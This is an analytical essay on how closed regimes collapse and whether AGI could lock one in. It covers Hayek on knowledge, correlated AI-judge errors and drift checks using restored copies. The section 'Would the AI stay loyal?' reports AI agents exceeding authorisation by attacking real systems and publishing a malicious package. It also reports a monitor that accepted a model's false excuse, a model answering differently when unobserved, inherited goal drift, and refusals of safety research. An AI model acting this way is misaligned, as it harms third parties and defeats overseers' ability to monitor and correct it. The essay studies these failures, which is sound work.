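China changed faster. Mao died in 1976, and after a brief power struggle Deng Xiaoping played down Maoist doctrine, returned farming to private hands in all but name and moved towards a market economy. Totalitarian rule ended, but the Communist Party continued to rule as a dictatorship.

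Caplan thinks these systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. He rejects the popular explanation that they changed because they didn't work, since Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. In a post for Econlib (2010), he called Gorbachev's generation half-hearted Communists and said that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

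Caplan blames the loss of faith mainly on the contrast with richer, freer countries, which senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves. A regime can protect its future leaders from such comparisons by cutting off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But totalitarian countries have trouble producing new ideas, so if isolation keeps them from borrowing any, they fall behind until their neighbours can overthrow them at little risk.

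A totalitarian government that ruled the whole world would not face this dilemma. Caplan estimated a 5% chance that one will emerge within 1,000 years and last for 1,000 more. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and 25% if only one country remains. These are guesses, as he says, but they show how heavily his argument relies on outside rivals.

The argument also covers only a few closed regimes. Caplan accepts that authoritarian governments face a much weaker dilemma, because many of them provide reasonable prosperity. Their officials can visit richer countries without becoming discouraged, and their economies can keep up.

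Leaders can also lose faith in a doctrine without losing the will to rule. ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse* compares the Beijing crackdown of 1989 with the failed Moscow coup of August 1991. In both cities, hardliners tried to preserve communist rule by force. Deng, China's chief reformer, sided with them, and his authority was just enough to overcome divisions in the army. Gorbachev refused to join the plotters, and their coup collapsed.

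Caplan's theory doesn't explain why two reformers behaved so differently. Part of the reason may be that leadership struggles don't reliably select for belief. In Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Joseph Torigian, who studies Chinese and Soviet leadership transitions, says that elite conflicts in China from Mao's time through the 1980s were about handling a suspicious leader who kept changing his mind, not about competing policy platforms. Someone good at that could turn out to be a hardliner or a reformer.

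### What a ruler cannot find out

Caplan thinks the Soviet leadership could have avoided collapse by considering only hardliners for the top job. But ambitious officials in a closed regime have good reason to hide any doubts, so their colleagues may not know who the hardliners are.

Rulers have the same difficulty with the whole population. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called it the dictator's dilemma, because a dictator can make people praise him but can't tell whether they mean it. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gives the example of the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, and their delegates begged him to sing after dinner and applauded wildly. Nero concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. An AI system trained on what frightened citizens say would be learning from similarly unreliable praise.

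Wintrobe argued that the more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him, and so the more reason he has to feel insecure. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested this reasoning with a mathematical model in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* Their opening example is Nicolae Ceauşescu, the communist ruler of Romania. In December 1989 he addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in Bucharest, where tens of thousands had cheered him in 1968. A film of the 1989 speech shows his shock when people jeered, and he was dead within four days.

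A calculation based on their model shows how fear makes applause less informative. Suppose a ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and popular rulers always draw cheers. In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler draws cheers 20% of the time. If people cheer, the chance that he is popular rises to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), or 77%. In a harsh regime, where people cheer an unpopular ruler 90% of the time, it rises only to 43%.

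But repression also makes it cheaper to crush a revolt, because the security forces are already on the payroll. Gehlbach and colleagues found that the two effects together produce different results at different levels of repression:

- Under mild repression, the opposition believes the cheers and doesn't challenge the ruler.
- Under moderate repression, a ruler who was unlikely to be popular in the first place may gamble that the cheers are sincere. The opposition gambles that they aren't, and if it is right, he falls.
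- Under severe repression, the ruler learns almost nothing from the cheers, but he can cheaply send out his forces as a precaution, and he survives.

More repression therefore doesn't always make a ruler less secure. A ruler can also ease the dilemma by holding elections he partly controls, since a win discourages challengers even if they suspect some fraud. This may be one reason mixed regimes are so common.

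In the model, the security forces always obey and always succeed, but Romania's army changed sides the day after Ceauşescu's speech. Dictators know this danger, so they try to buy loyalty as well as compel it. According to an Independent Institute review of Wintrobe's book, they pay supporters more than those supporters could earn elsewhere. This works especially well in a dictatorship, where people have few opportunities outside the government's control.

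### Why a quiet country can erupt

Revolutions often surprise the revolutionaries as well as the rulers. Kuran (1989) collected examples in *Sparks and prairie fires*. Early in 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see Russia's revolution. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

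Kuran, an economist, explained such surprises by preference falsification, his term for expressing a political preference in public that differs from one's private one. In his model, people know that a single voice will hardly affect the outcome, so they weigh the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of lying. As the opposition grows, joining it becomes safer, and more people say what they think.

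Like the neighbours deciding when loud music must stop, each person therefore waits for a certain number of others, his or her threshold, before protesting. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had analysed thresholds of this kind in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Imagine two countries of ten people each, with these thresholds:

| Country | Thresholds | People who protest |
|---|---|---|
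| A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In country A, each new protester brings out the next until all ten are in the street. In country B, the second person is slightly more cautious and won't join until two others are protesting. Nobody else will join when there is only one protester, so the first person protests alone.

Before anyone protests, the two countries look the same. Even a ruler who knew the average threshold would see little difference, since it is 4.5 in A and 4.6 in B. Country B's government seems to have nine loyal subjects out of ten, though all nine may privately hate it. If a bread shortage or a rumour makes the second person a little bolder, everyone will soon be protesting. Historians can then find plenty of real grievances and conclude that the revolution was inevitable.

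The example exaggerates how much depends on one person. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in people's behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such small differences in thresholds. If anyone in country B joins the first protester on impulse, there are two people in the street, and the rest follow. A country like B may therefore not stay quiet for long.

Kuran later applied his theory to eastern Europe in *Now out of Never*, arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist rule had given their governments an "aura of invincibility". Opp, Voss and Gern, in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution*, surveyed 1,300 residents of Leipzig, where some of the largest East German protests took place. They found that political rather than economic discontent was a major reason for taking part. This fits Kuran's account, but the survey dates from 1990, when people had reason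 to exaggerate their earlier opposition.

Nobody can measure thresholds reliably in advance, so the theory explains why revolutions are surprising without predicting when they will come. It also doesn't explain why some crowds win and others lose. Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956, and the Chinese army cleared Tiananmen Square in 1989. Later that year Gorbachev chose not to use Soviet troops to save the East German government. The day after the Berlin Wall fell, his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev welcomed its fall in his diary, according to The New York Review of Books. The East German crowds succeeded partly because leaders in Moscow had lost the will to stop them, as Caplan's account would suggest.

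A successful revolution may also lead to another closed regime. Kuran observed that revolutionary governments repress and indoctrinate people, even those who risked their lives for the revolution. He suggested that the new rulers remember how quickly their predecessors' support vanished and fear the same fate.

### Can a closed regime solve the succession problem?

European monarchies found a partial solution to the succession problem. The death of a king could set off civil and international wars, as OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes. If a king had no clear heir, his nobles had little reason to stay loyal as he aged, because nobody could promise to reward them after he died. But an heir with a clear claim had a motive to overthrow him.

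Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, reduces both dangers. Everyone knows who comes next, and a son is usually young enough to wait. In *Delivering Stability*, Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) compared primogeniture with election by the elite and with agnatic seniority, under which the king's brothers inherit before his sons. They studied 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800, and counted a monarch as deposed if domestic enemies murdered him or forced him out, or if he died in a civil war.

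| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Average age gap between monarch and successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Strong kings may have found it easier to introduce primogeniture, in which case their strength might explain the result. Kokkonen and Sundell also compared periods within the same state and found that the risk of deposition was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. This comparison rules out lasting differences between states as the explanation, but kings might still have introduced primogeniture just as they were becoming stronger. The researchers also counted a new succession law only if it produced an heir who survived his first year on the throne, which leaves out failed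 attempts and may make primogeniture look somewhat safer than it was.

States with primogeniture were also more likely to stay independent. Of the 19 that used it throughout, ten were still independent in 1800, and foreign enemies had conquered only one of the other nine. All 11 states that kept to election or seniority lost their independence, nine of them to invaders. In the short run, however, primogeniture seems to have made kings more vulnerable to foreign enemies, perhaps because it put inexperienced or incapable heirs on the throne.

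It is less clear that sharing power with a parliament protected rulers. Monarchs in states with parliaments were about half as likely to be deposed as those in states without them, but this difference disappeared when Kokkonen and Sundell compared each state with itself over time. Primogeniture made rulers safer without letting anyone criticise them or vote them out.

Hereditary succession doesn't solve Caplan's problem, because an heir can inherit the throne without inheriting his father's beliefs. It also requires people to accept that a family has a right to rule, which few modern dictators can count on. North Korea's ruling family has nevertheless passed power from father to son twice.

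### Which causes come from closed rule itself?

Closed rule deprives rulers of information, because when a government punishes critics, people hide their opinions and officials hide bad news. Caplan partly blames this for Stalin's refusal to believe that Hitler was about to invade. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which the damage grows over time, because repression gives a dictator more to lose, so he comes to value loyalty above competence and makes worse decisions, including disastrous wars. Yet Stalin's regime survived the invasion, and Mao's survived the famine it caused. Closed rulers can survive terrible mistakes if their forces stay loyal and no rival is strong enough to take advantage.

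According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, external competition, internal resistance and succession have ended totalitarian regimes. All three depend on conditions that closed rule doesn't create. Succession is a problem because rulers die, and Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine could have kept them in peak health. Coups happen because rulers need human helpers. Kokkonen and Sundell cite Milan Svolik's finding that most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so unconstitutionally, and that members of the ruling elite arranged more than two-thirds of those exits. Popular revolts usually succeed only when soldiers won't shoot or leaders won't order them to.

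A closed regime can't lose a war without an enemy, and its officials can't envy freer countries if there are none. The unforeseen problems Deutsch describes, such as a new disease, could still destroy a society without rivals, but none of the regimes discussed here fell that way. They fell or changed course while their rulers were mortal, their enforcers were human and freer countries existed. If technology removed those conditions, the history of these regimes would be a poor guide to how long a closed regime could last.

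## Could advanced AI let a closed regime last indefinitely?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence could end a regime's dependence on mortal rulers and human soldiers. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for at least millions of years, such as protecting democracy or keeping everyone revering one religion.

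Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they make two large assumptions. The first is that people have learned to align AGI, meaning to build it so that it competently pursues the goals they intend. The second is that one institution is already dominant, with no military or economic rival. Finnveden and colleagues are fairly confident that such an institution could store its goals and defend itself. They can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift, so they are less sure that its AI systems would keep to those goals.

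### Storing the founders' goals

A written constitution doesn't record how its founders would answer questions that arise later. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the founders' goals in a mind instead. An AGI could spend a long time discussing with the founders how their principles apply to hard cases, and later generations could start up a copy and ask it. If scientists learn to emulate human brains in software, later generations could consult emulations of the founders instead.

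Digital error correction would keep the stored mind unchanged, and copies in different places would protect it from accidents. Suppose a regime keeps five copies on different continents. Each has a 1% chance of being destroyed in any century, and engineers replace any lost copies at the end of each century. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five are lost in the same century is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. Over a million years, which is 10,000 centuries, the risk is about one in a million.

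This calculation fails if a single event can destroy every copy. If saboteurs have a 1 in 10,000 chance each century of destroying all five at once, the chance that the record survives a million years drops to 37%. More copies don't help if the same attack reaches all of them. Finnveden and colleagues accept that errors stop being independent when the interference is large enough, as when a meteor hits a whole computer. They rely on distance to protect the copies from accidents, and on the institution's dominance to protect them from attackers.

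### Getting AI to carry them out

A dominant institution would face an easier alignment problem than today's AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI, and it could ban rival systems, so its own wouldn't have to be the best available. It could then use slow and expensive methods, such as studying a system's internal workings for years before trusting it. The system's goals wouldn't have to match the founders' perfectly either. A ruler might prefer an AI that mostly shared his values to a long line of human heirs whose values drifted a little further from his with each generation.

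If nobody solves even this easier problem, Finnveden and colleagues think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than ordinary politics is to continue.

Aligning an AI at the start isn't enough, because it has to keep learning about the world to act in it. Error correction protects stored data from damage, but it doesn't stop a system from reaching new conclusions by processing that data correctly. People's values seem to be mixed up with their habits, intuitions and beliefs, so learning can change them, and the same may be true of AGI.

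Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose checking experienced systems against restored copies of the original. For an important decision, the procedure might run as follows:

1. The institution starts several fresh copies of the original AI, which have had no chance to drift.
2. It tells them only what they need to know, and gives different copies the facts and arguments in a different order.
3. The copies question the experienced system and discuss the decision with one another.
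4. If they think the experienced system has abandoned a principle they never wanted broken, the institution resets it.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. For routine work, a regime could use a simpler method. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it could save a snapshot of one perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

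If some argument led every copy astray, the institution could forbid anyone to consider it. An incoherent set of values might survive because nobody was allowed to examine it. In the extreme case, the institution would halt philosophy, technology and social change. This is very close to Deutsch's static society, except that machines would suppress change.

### What if the judges share a flaw?

Finnveden and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among many AI systems to deal with drift that is effectively random. Suppose five judges each have a 1% chance of having drifted on a given question. If they drift independently, a majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions, or about once in 280 years at one decision a day. With fifteen judges, the majority would be wrong less than once in a trillion decisions.

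But restored copies of one AI have the same training, and so the same blind spots. In the next table, each judge still has a 1% chance of error, but part of that chance comes from a flaw that affects all five at once.

| Share of each judge's errors that comes from the common flaw | How often the majority of five is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | about 1 in 100,000 |
| A tenth | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Half | about 1 in 200 |
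| All | 1 in 100 |

Even if all five judges share only a tenth of their errors, the majority is wrong about a hundred times as often as it would be if their errors were independent, or once every two or three years at one decision a day. Adding judges can't bring the error rate below 1 in 1,000, because they have the same flaw.

Present-day AI models make many of the same errors, even when the models come from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether the second follows from the first. All nine were wrong on 51 of the questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the effective number of independent judges is *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).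 With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise it above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6.

Better models may not solve this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from different companies that were 91–93% accurate at picking the better of two responses. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer. This overlap can lead a group to outvote a member that is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

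These tests show that agreement among AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks. But they measured knowledge and judgement, not loyalty, so they don't show how often restored copies would drift together. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a safeguard against random drift. For drift with a common cause, they rely on testing and on tools for reading a system's internal states, so their case depends mostly on whether those tools work.

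### Defending the institution

Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution could handle both disasters and rebels. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the natural risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years, so an AI institution would have to be much hardier than humanity. They argue that it would be, because germs can't infect computers and machines with nuclear power could outlast the years of darkness after a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption.

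To guard against rebels, the institution could assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, and the price has historically fallen fast. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that a regime would need to go so far. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. If no essential work depended on human beings, the regime could even let people say what they liked, since its critics might still have no means of removing it.

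Deutsch would object that a society which forbids inquiry will eventually meet a problem nobody foresaw. Finnveden and colleagues reply in effect that a civilisation willing to stagnate would create few new problems for itself, and that the known natural ones are manageable. That is a fair answer for known dangers, but they admit they are unsure about cybersecurity, since a single hack might do worldwide damage in a highly centralised world. Even a regime that eventually fell could be a catastrophe, because one that lasted 10,000 years would have outlived every government in history.

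### Rulers who never die

MacAskill adds ways for people, not only institutions, to keep their values in power. The simplest is immortality. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Copies of Stalin might come into conflict with one another, though. Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy of a person could pursue its own happiness at odds with the others. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years, because most lose power in some other way first. But that average is a poor guide to rulers like Stalin and Mao, who were secure until they died.

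A ruler could also design his successors and subjects. Most new minds after AGI will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds want. MacAskill thinks the people of a future dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because they would have been designed to. Such a regime would not need censorship or secret police. It would also avoid the dictator's dilemma, since the ruler would already know the opinions he had chosen for his subjects.

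The third method is self-modification. A zealot might alter his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith, or make himself want to obey a religious teacher and want to keep that desire. Free discussion could then no longer correct him. People might modify themselves this way under social pressure, to prove their loyalty.

None of these technologies has to be ready when a regime takes power. MacAskill describes a government that can secure itself for ten years, uses those ten years to secure the next twenty, and uses those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling and the regime had a 10% chance of falling in each one, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years. It would probably fall in the end, unless its risk of falling in each period also kept shrinking.

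MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely possible futures differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He therefore expects events this century to settle a large part of how well things go in the long run. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement. It also covers good outcomes, such as liberal principles that last because AGI enforces them, so it isn't the probability of a permanent dictatorship.

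### Would evolution wear the regime down?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller doubts that any regime could be permanent in a species that reproduces. In a forum post, *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, he argues that people who were better at resisting or exploiting the system would leave more descendants in each generation. The rulers would change too, as their heirs inherited different temperaments. He asked for any plausible account of a totalitarian system lasting more than a hundred generations, or roughly 2,500 years.

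When commenters suggested that an AI could rule without evolving, Miller replied that if the AI's values and methods are fixed, its subjects will eventually find a weakness, as gazelles would escape a cheetah that never learned new tactics. If the AI adapts quickly enough to stay ahead of them, Miller argued, its values will change too, and the regime won't be permanent.

Commenters replied that human evolution is very slow compared with AI, and that a regime could interfere with evolution by engineering docile people, controlling who has children or ending ageing. One pointed out that bodies have kept their cells under control for hundreds of millions of years, although some cells escape that control and become cancers. This comparison shows that a system of control can last a very long time, but because each body dies within a century or so, it doesn't show that a single ruler can.

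Miller's dilemma also holds only if a system can't keep its goals while changing its methods. Finnveden and colleagues designed their checks to make this possible, and they add that digital copying can avoid the random errors that biological evolution depends on. Nobody has shown that goals and methods can stay separate for thousands of years in a system that keeps learning, but if they can, evolution would not stop a closed regime from lasting that long.

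Miller's question about motive is harder to answer. An AI that could do everything for itself would gain nothing by exploiting people, so he thinks it might get rid of them. The danger would then be extinction rather than endless oppression. A human dictator, however, may want subjects for reasons other than their labour.

### Where would a dominant institution come from?

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), a defence of markets and democracy for the far future, Goldstein and Salib say that the kind of dominant institution the argument requires has never existed. They therefore think the main question about lock-in is the political one of whether and how such an institution could emerge. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming dominant. If AGI arrives in liberal democracies, they see no obvious path from there to a single unchallengeable power.

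In one path that Finnveden and colleagues suggested, groups with different values might agree to build AI systems that enforce a compromise between them, and give those systems the military power to do it. Goldstein and Salib ask why anyone would want this, when contracts, laws and elections already let people make commitments of varying strength and length.

The lack of a precedent is weak evidence by itself, since until recently no technology could have supported a world government. A country might also become dominant without anyone's agreement. MacAskill thinks AI could speed up research so much that a small lead becomes a decisive advantage. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, suggests that being a few months ahead could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. If a closed country gained such a lead, it would lack the safeguards that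 Goldstein and Salib describe to restrain it. A small group might also use AI to seize power within a democracy.

A closed regime might not need to dominate the world to last. MacAskill argues that if new technology made defence much easier than attack, each power could keep its own territory indefinitely. A dictatorship would then be safe from invasion, though its officials could still see how people lived elsewhere. Karnofsky considers military competition the source of change most likely to survive advanced AI. He doesn't think it would necessarily favour openness, because it could fill the world with whichever beings worked hardest and fought most aggressively.

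Goldstein and Salib are right that the technical argument is little help in estimating how likely lock-in is. It is about what a dominant institution could do. How likely such an institution is to emerge depends on how fast AI improves, how evenly it spreads and how governments respond.

### Would the AI stay loyal?

AI could also bring a new kind of political actor into a closed regime. Goldstein and Salib argue that Finnveden and colleagues overlook conflicts between leaders and AI agents with their own goals. Agents with little wealth, for instance, might press for redistribution as poor citizens once did. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Autonomous agents could work against the regime and break its laws. The regime would have trouble punishing them and could not count on their loyalty.

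This objection amounts to denying that the regime has solved alignment. If it hasn't, the AI systems that replace the ruler's human supporters might betray him, just as those supporters might have. That would make his rule less secure, but it wouldn't necessarily make the society more open, since the AI systems could take his place.

Evidence from 2026 shows that developers can't yet guarantee how their AI systems will behave. In September, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computers during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models online. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence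 in favour of carrying on.

The incidents bear directly on the safeguards that Finnveden and colleagues propose:

- **Testing.** Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.
- **Supervision.** One type of AI monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. Other monitors would have caught it.
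- **Restored copies.** Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, without the history that led up to it. They were much more likely to recognise a real system, which suggests that a copy with less context can notice what an experienced one has explained away.

In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real behaviour, and the models were working without their usual safeguards. They never hid their actions or pursued any goal beyond the assigned task. A dictator might not object to an AI that is reckless on his behalf, but he would have more reason to worry about monitors that accept a bad excuse.

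The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in July. Its *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in a security test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain. A model's own answers may not settle such questions. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 about the harm its malicious package might have done, it answered inconsistently and admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A restored copy's answers about its values may therefore be a poor guide to what it will do.

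Other results are more reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed case. However, two of the models often refused to take part in such research, and a ruler would count refusal as a failure too.

Resetting a system may not remove goal drift, because a fresh copy can pick it up from the records it inherits. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI agents to maximise a fund's profits, then sent them messages urging them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 rounds, all the newer models kept to their goal. But when they took over from an older model that had already drifted, many continued in its direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. An institution could withhold the earlier records, but the copy would then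 know less about the situation it had to judge. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also identifies accumulated context as a cause of drift, along with outside pressure and the agent's own values.

Today's systems are therefore far less loyal than the argument assumes, since they sometimes fail within hours and would have to stay reliable for centuries. This doesn't refute Finnveden and colleagues, who assume that a dominant institution could spend as much time and money as it wanted on solving alignment. The newer Claude models already behave better than Mythos 5 did.

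A closed regime may find the remaining work of making AI loyal harder than an open society would. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four incidents, and its staff found it while gathering records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI. A ruler who wanted perfectly loyal machines would need engineers who dared to tell him that the machines weren't loyal, at least until the problem was solved, after which he might never need honest critics again.

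## Can AI supply the knowledge that central rule has lacked?

A ruler whose machines obey him still has to know what to tell them to do. Critics of central rule have long argued that no government can gather the knowledge it would need to run a whole society. People also hide bad news from closed governments. AI might reduce both problems. But a closed regime has to both control its population and learn what is going wrong in the country, and so far there is better evidence that AI helps with control.

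### Hayek's case against the planner

The best-known argument about knowledge and planning comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He was answering economists who thought that a planning board with enough information could direct an entire economy. Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he pointed out that an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places. Someone knows that a machine is standing idle, that a ship is about to sail half empty or that a colleague's skills would be more useful in another job.

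This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is soon out of date. Part of it is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't readily put it into words or data. Hayek argued, without using the word "tacit", that such knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics. Officials compiling statistics have to lump together things that differ in place or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences.

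Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone collecting it. Hayek's example was tin:

1. Somewhere in the world a source of tin dries up, or someone finds a new use for the metal.
2. The price of tin rises.
3. Firms that use tin economise on it or switch to substitutes, without needing to know why it has become scarce.
4. The prices of the substitutes change too, and the firms that use them adjust in turn.

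Few of the people who adjust to a price change will ever hear what caused it. Hayek conceded that a single mind with all the facts might conceivably reach the same result, though it would have to calculate something like prices. His case therefore rests largely on how hard it is to bring all the facts to one place, and AI might make that easier.

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek added that competition creates knowledge as well as spreading it. A planner can't collect this knowledge beforehand because it doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody knows how cheaply a factory can make a new kind of shoe, or how many people will buy it, until some firm tries and its rivals try to do better.

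Hayek argued against central planning, which a closed society can do without. China's Communist Party has kept its monopoly of power while markets set most prices. Hayek also thought that economic problems arise only because things change, and that planning would be far less difficult if a government could make detailed plans for long periods and keep to them. A regime willing to stagnate, like the one Finnveden and colleagues imagined, would therefore need much less of this knowledge than one that wanted to grow.

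### What if head office can copy what the manager knows?

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that advanced AI will tend to move economic control to the centre. It can turn tacit, local knowledge into data that a firm can copy, and it can process far more data than the staff of any head office. The two economists use a model of a firm to show how this would work, and one of their examples is a chain of cafés.

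Each café's manager can learn what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify how hard she should try to learn it. A manager who owns her café keeps part of the benefit even if she falls out with head office, so she tries harder than one who would leave with nothing. Head office can coordinate the cafés, which makes everyone's effort more productive.

If only the manager can know her café's customers, head office gains nothing by owning the building, because the café is useless without her. The model then implies that the business as a whole does better when managers own their cafés. This is Hayek's conclusion that decisions should rest with the person on the spot.

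Now suppose that AI can learn the neighbourhood's tastes from sales records. Head office can then own that knowledge along with the ovens. In the model, central ownership is sure to produce more if

*λ* > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + *α* × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of cafés and *K* is the number that head office can keep track of. Coordination makes extra effort *λ* times as productive. The last term, *α*, is the share of the benefit of her extra effort that a manager could achieve without head office. For a chain of nine cafés, *λ* has to exceed these values:

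| Cafés that head office can keep track of | Managers achieve 20% alone | Managers achieve 80% alone |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 2 |

If head office can follow only three cafés and managers achieve little alone, coordination has to make effort nearly four times as productive. If AI lets head office follow all nine, making effort just over 25% more productive is enough. Central ownership can still be better below these thresholds, for instance if head office's own effort matters much more than the managers'.

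Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's early evidence comes mostly from older technology. In the 1980s a computer system at the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies told shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Other research has found that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

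These trends fit the theory, but large retailers have also gained from cheap imports and their power to bargain with suppliers. A large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, so its market share is a poor measure of how centralized its decisions are. And Walmart has never had to replace the price system. It buys from competing suppliers, and customers who dislike what it stocks can shop elsewhere.

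The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could just as well move control away from the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb points out that much of a café chain's tacit knowledge is at headquarters, among people who understand marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers much of the local work. If AI gives everyone the skills of headquarters staff, a café owner may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it on an innovation task.

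Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility, but expect the centre to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb also doubts that we can learn much about command economies from a model of firms. If we can, he says, the opposite version of the model would predict a new era of "entrepreneurial democratic capitalism". He is right that we can't settle the matter with the model alone, because the result depends on whose knowledge AI copies and who gets to use the AI.

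Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that local decisions may be better in turbulent times, and in rare situations where AI has little past data to learn from. They expect this human advantage to shrink as AI improves. Until then, central control would work worst in a crisis, when a regime is most likely to fall.

### Getting people to reveal what they know

Goldstein and Salib argue that computers have made it much easier to aggregate information, which means combining what people have already revealed. But they argue that it is unclear how even advanced AI could replace markets in eliciting information, which means getting people to reveal it. People often can't tell a planner how much they value something, because they find out when they have to choose between real products at real prices.

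Suppose every shop in a country sells only brown shoes, and a computer records every sale. The records will show exactly how many brown shoes people bought, but not how many buyers would have paid extra for black ones. To find that out, somebody has to offer black shoes, because better analysis of the same records won't reveal it.

An AI planner could run such experiments, as online shops do when they show customers different offers. It could also interview millions of people at once. Goldstein and Salib may be too pessimistic about what a planner could get people to reveal. But the experiments would work only if people had real alternatives, and the interviews would work only if people thought it safe to be honest.

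A closed regime can meet these conditions more easily for goods such as shoes than for politics. It can use markets to gather economic knowledge, and letting people choose between shops poses little danger to it. But it would no longer be closed if it let people choose between governments or argue freely about which would be better.

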